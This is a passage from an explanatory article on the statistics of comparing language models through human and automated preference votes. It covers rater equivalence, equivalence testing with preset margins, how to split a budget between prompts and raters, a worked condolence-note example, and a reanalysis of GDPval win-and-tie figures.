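Resnick and colleagues also recommend scoring a judge against one rater at a time and averaging the results, instead of against a majority vote. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that picks A will satisfy 60% of them. Against the majority of a very large panel, the same judge would score nearly 100%, which hides the fact that 40% of people don't prefer A. They make an exception for questions with an objective answer where all mistakes are equally harmful, and recommend checking the judge against the truth in those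 cases if possible.

When raters are divided over a pair, having the judge state a probability is better than having it pick a winner. Either pick agrees with half of the raters on an evenly split pair, so accuracy cannot penalise overconfidence. *Cross-entropy* can, because it is a loss that grows as the judge gives less probability to the observed answer. On such a pair, a judge that gives A a 50% chance has an average loss of 1 bit, while one that gives A a 90% chance has an average loss of 1.74 bits.

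The paper's three case studies show how the results vary, although none involves a language model as a judge. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 4.24 raters before the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and 7.63 after. A classifier of news credibility was worth only 0.48, meaning that asking one person about half of the items would have been as informative. Votes on Reddit images were worth 2.39 raters when predicting which of two images people would prefer. This figure rose to 11.41 when the researchers combined the raters' judgments in a cruder way, because the Reddit votes were then compared with a weaker panel. Researchers should therefore report how they combined the raters' judgments.

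Rater equivalence also treats raters as interchangeable. A judge could be equivalent to three raters overall but work much better for people who want secular notes than for those who want a prayer. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group, which requires enough raters from each.

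## From a split vote to a claim about the models

### Testing for equal shares

A common first step with votes of 11, 10, 10 and 9 is a chi-square test of equal shares. If the four condolence notes are equally popular, each should get about 10 votes. The test squares each note's difference from 10, divides by 10 and adds up the results:

χ² = (1² + 0² + 0² + 1²) / 10 = 0.2

With three degrees of freedom, p is 0.98. If the notes were equally popular, the votes would almost always split at least this unevenly, so they are no evidence against equal shares.

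The forty votes don't rule out that the four notes are equally popular, but they give little reason to believe it either. Suppose that among all raters, 35% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and 20% each prefer C and D. A test on forty votes would detect this difference only about 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for A's share, calculated from the actual votes, runs from 16% to 43%, so A could be the clear favourite or the least popular note.

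*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tests whether compressed models perform as well as the originals. It committed in advance to this rule: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". Without such a rule, anyone could claim that two models are equal by running a study too small to detect a difference.

### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the models differ by enough to matter, and checks whether the data reject it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. For a pairwise win rate with a margin of five points on either side of 50%, the researcher then tests whether the data rule out a win rate of 45% or less, and whether they rule out 55% or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within the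 margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

For the 20 to 20 split between A and B, the interval runs from 37% to 63%, so the test fails. If 1,000 independent votes split 510 to 490, the interval would run from 48.4% to 53.6% and the test would succeed. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of success is about

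n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

| Margin | Win rates that count as equivalent | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40% to 60% | 215 |
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | 860 |
| 3 points | 47% to 53% | 2,380 |

If the true win rate is 52%, a study with a five-point margin needs about 1,700 votes, because the result can vary less before it crosses 55%. A tie button reduces that number. If each tie counts as half a win and 40% of answers are ties, the study needs 40% fewer votes.

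The margin should depend on what the result is for. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, which might matter on a leaderboard but not to someone deciding whether to use the cheaper of two models. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, on the grounds that this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 so that readers could choose their own.

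A margin chosen after seeing the data can't test equivalence, since every result is equivalent within a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data and therefore calls them exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. For the 20 to 20 split, the bound is 13 points, so the researcher may say that the votes rule out a win rate above 63% or below 37%, but not that the notes are equally popular.

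A difference can also be real and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well language models solved puzzles in English and in Korean, with a margin of ten percentage points. Four models showed a statistically significant gap, but none of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the margin was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the 90% interval for the difference between two models ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The models therefore counted as equivalent, but a margin of 0.2 would not have supported that conclusion.

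### Equal on average or equal on every prompt?

Even a precise win rate of 50% is only an average. In the table below, half of the prompts ask models A and B for condolence notes and half ask for wedding toasts.

| | Equal on every prompt | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate on condolence notes | 50% | 90% |
| A's win rate on wedding toasts | 50% | 10% |
| A's win rate in the study | 50% | 50% |
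| A's win rate for someone whose prompts are 80% condolence notes | 50% | 74% |
| Chance that two raters agree on the same prompt | 50% | 82% |

If the study were large enough, both columns would pass an equivalence test on the overall win rate. Either model will do in the first column, but in the second the better choice depends on what the user writes. The arithmetic would be the same if the categories were religious and secular users instead of condolence notes and wedding toasts, except that raters would then disagree about the same prompt.

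Leaderboards average over whatever mix of prompts their users submit. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined votes from one leaderboard and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. One model, minimax-m1, did much better on mathematics than its overall rank suggested. The paper also reports that users picked a winner in 79% of cases where outputs barely differed, which adds noise to the overall ranking.

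*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and predict how well each competing model would do on it. This gives a separate ranking for every prompt or set of prompts, which a service can use to send each request to the most suitable model. But narrower rankings are based on less evidence. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that one model rose from third to a statistically clear first place on prompts that required specificity, while many other apparent differences between models were not statistically meaningful.

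The wording of prompts can also hide a difference. In one analysis of coding problems, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o tied 93% of the time on the original prompts. On prompts rewritten to suit an AI researcher, ties fell to 68% and GPT-5.1's wins rose from 3% to 31%, so the high tie rate on the original prompts would have been a poor guide for that user.

### More prompts or more raters?

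With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect a few votes on many prompts or many votes on a few. The table shows ways to divide 1,200 votes in the "opposite strengths" example, assuming the researcher draws prompts at random and every vote comes from a different person.

| Prompts × raters per prompt | Standard error of the overall win rate | Standard error of the win rate on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
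| 1,200 × 1 | 1.4 points | 30 points |
| 120 × 10 | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 30 × 40 | 7.4 points | 4.7 points |

One rater per prompt is best for estimating the overall win rate, because each new prompt also reduces the error from the choice of prompts. But finding out whether people are divided over a prompt requires several raters for that prompt.

This difference in aims helps to explain why published advice conflicts. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated human labels based on five real datasets, along with one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the labels and another whose answers were slightly distorted. They checked how many human labels a study needed to detect that the first model was better. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough with at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient set of labels almost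 always had more than ten raters per item. Measures that compared the full distribution of answers gained the most from extra raters.

By contrast, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that one or two raters per item gave the lowest error for most budgets. Its crowdworkers helped check descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. The goal was an accurate overall score for each description, and disagreement over a single input mattered little. The final design used two raters for each of 90 inputs.

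Both calculations become too optimistic if the same people judge many items and the analysis treats every answer as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On a dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the p-value for 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. These studies compared labels with labels, so the numbers may not apply to preferences between outputs, but the same problem arises there. If twelve people supply all the votes, adding prompts will not make the group more representative.

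Automated judges have the same limitation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used nine judges to score several sets of items and calculated how many judges and items a reliable comparison would need. Below a certain number of judges, adding more items could not make the comparison reliable.

### A complete study of two models

Suppose a researcher wants to compare models A and B as writers of condolence notes and can afford about 15 hours of raters' time. The researcher writes 48 prompts, each about a different bereaved person, and each model writes one note per prompt. Forty raters, recruited at random from likely users, each judge 12 pairs in shuffled order, so every pair gets ten votes. They say which note they would rather send, or press "equally good". (There is also a button for "both bad", but nobody presses it here.)

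Each rater also judges five pairs with a clear winner and, a week later, repeats five of the original pairs chosen at random. That makes 22 judgements per rater and 880 in total, at about a minute each. The researcher separately checks the texts for features people care about, such as whether a note mentions faith. Before collecting any votes, the researcher sets an equivalence margin of five points.

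These are invented results for three scenarios:

| | Taste | Indifference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A, votes for B, ties | 216, 216, 48 | 96, 96, 288 | 160, 160, 160 |
| Same winner again, when raters named a winner both times | 165 of 170 | 16 of 32 | 50 of 92 |
| Correct on clear-winner pairs | 198 of 200 | 197 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Prompts on which only one note mentions faith | 44 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
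| A's win rate, counting ties as half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% confidence interval | 40% to 60% | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |

A forced choice would have produced about 240 votes for each model in all three scenarios.

In the taste scenario, twenty raters choose A's notes ten times out of twelve on average, and the other twenty choose B's just as often. A's notes usually mention faith and B's do not. The models fail the equivalence test, even though the votes are exactly even, because another forty raters might include 24 from one camp and 16 from the other, which would move the win rate to about 58%. If the researcher had treated the 480 votes as independent, the interval would have been 46% to 54%, and the test would have passed. The report should say:

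Raters split evenly between the models overall because about half consistently preferred A's notes, which usually mention faith, and half consistently preferred B's secular notes. Which model is better therefore depends on the user.

In the indifference scenario, raters mostly call a tie. When they name a winner twice, they contradict themselves half the time. They clearly read the notes, because they almost always spot the worse one in a clear-winner pair. The notes also differ little, so the result would not necessarily hold if one model started offering prayers. The report should say:

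> On these prompts, raters showed no lasting preference between the models' similar notes, and the overall win rate was equivalent to 50% within a preset margin of five percentage points.

In the error scenario, three quarters of the answers are random clicks, spread evenly over A, B and the tie button. Random clicks are right on a third of clear-winner pairs, so the expected score is 25% + 75%/3, or 50%. The votes pass the equivalence test comfortably, because careless answers pull the win rate towards 50% whatever the models are like. An equivalence test therefore means little unless the study has shown that its raters could detect a difference. The report should say:

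> The votes do not support a comparison of the models, because raters identified the better note in only half of the clear-winner pairs.

Whatever its result, a study should publish the counts behind its claim, including ties, along with the exact question, the number of raters and prompts, the time before the repeat votes, and the margin. It should also publish the individual votes with an anonymous code for each rater. Without those codes, nobody else could have found the two camps in the taste scenario or calculated the correct confidence interval.

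### Rereading GDPval

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI evaluation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a sales presentation or a care schedule. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

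The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%, so the model lost more often than it won, however many of the 47.6% were ties. It is less certain that humans would keep this lead on new tasks. The 95% interval for the 47.6% would be about 45% to 50% if all 1,980 comparisons were independent and about 41% to 54% if the nine comparisons for each task always agreed, so the true interval is somewhere in between.

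"Wins or ties" is a generous measure, because two equally good competitors will each score above 50% if there are any ties. With a tie rate of t, parity is at (1 + t)/2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) later published separate figures for clear wins, from which the ties and losses follow by subtraction:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
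| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking is well above parity, which at its tie rate is 60.6% wins or ties. But more than half of its 32-point improvement over GPT-5 comes from ties. Expert graders may have found its work harder to distinguish in quality from the professionals', or their grading instructions may have changed. Separating wins from ties also changes the comparison between the two newer models, which differ by 3 points on wins or ties but by 10 on wins alone.

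OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives only the combined figure for each model: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures show that all three models did well against the professionals, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models compare with one another. If OpenAI used the same design as before, each figure has a standard error of about 1 to 3 points. Experts also compared each model's work with a human's, not with another model's, so they might strongly prefer one model's work to another's even when both usually beat the human's.

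### What the experts' agreement shows

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one expert chose a win and the other a tie. This figure averages over all the models. Agreement was higher for weak models, because almost every expert ranked their work below the human's. By chance, two graders would agree on 78% of comparisons for GPT-4o, which won only 12.5%, but on about 50% for a model that wins about half the time. The average therefore needs a separate chance correction for each model.

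The paper calls kappa and alpha less applicable because its scores are ordered (loss, tie, win), but Krippendorff's alpha can use the same distances between scores as the paper's own measure. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a similar raw agreement of 72.1% corresponded to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421.

Even for a model near parity, 71% agreement could arise in different ways. If ties are rare, experts might divide about 82 to 18 on every task, or they might agree unanimously on 42% of tasks and split evenly on the rest. Experts would favour one output on most tasks in the first case, whereas in the second, the even splits on more than half of the tasks could reflect taste, indifference or error.

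Other results in the paper point to real differences between the models. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. Win rates also varied widely between sectors and file types. So someone who needs correct calculations might reasonably choose a model with a lower overall score.

In the paper, a second set of experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, acceptable but worse than the human's in nearly half, and better in 23%. They therefore treated the losing work as usable in about 70% of ratings. The 23% might reflect different tastes, errors in the first round or errors in the second. The option for "better" was also worded as disagreement with the first expert, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

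Patwardhan and colleagues describe no repeated judgements or control pairs. The following data would help to settle how to read the spread of choices:

| Data | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Every vote, with codes for the task, the attempt and the expert | Do experts split on most tasks, or mostly agree on each while different tasks favour different sides? |
| Repeated comparisons by the same expert | Would the same expert choose the same work again? |
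| Comparisons with a deliberately spoiled piece of work | Do experts notice important faults? |
| Comparisons between two professionals' work on the same task | How often do experts tie or disagree when both competitors are qualified people? |

The first item requires no new grading. The others take a lot of experts' time, because each comparison took over an hour on average, but they need not cover every task. Repeating 100 randomly chosen comparisons would take a little over 100 hours, compared with roughly 2,000 for the original grading of a single model.
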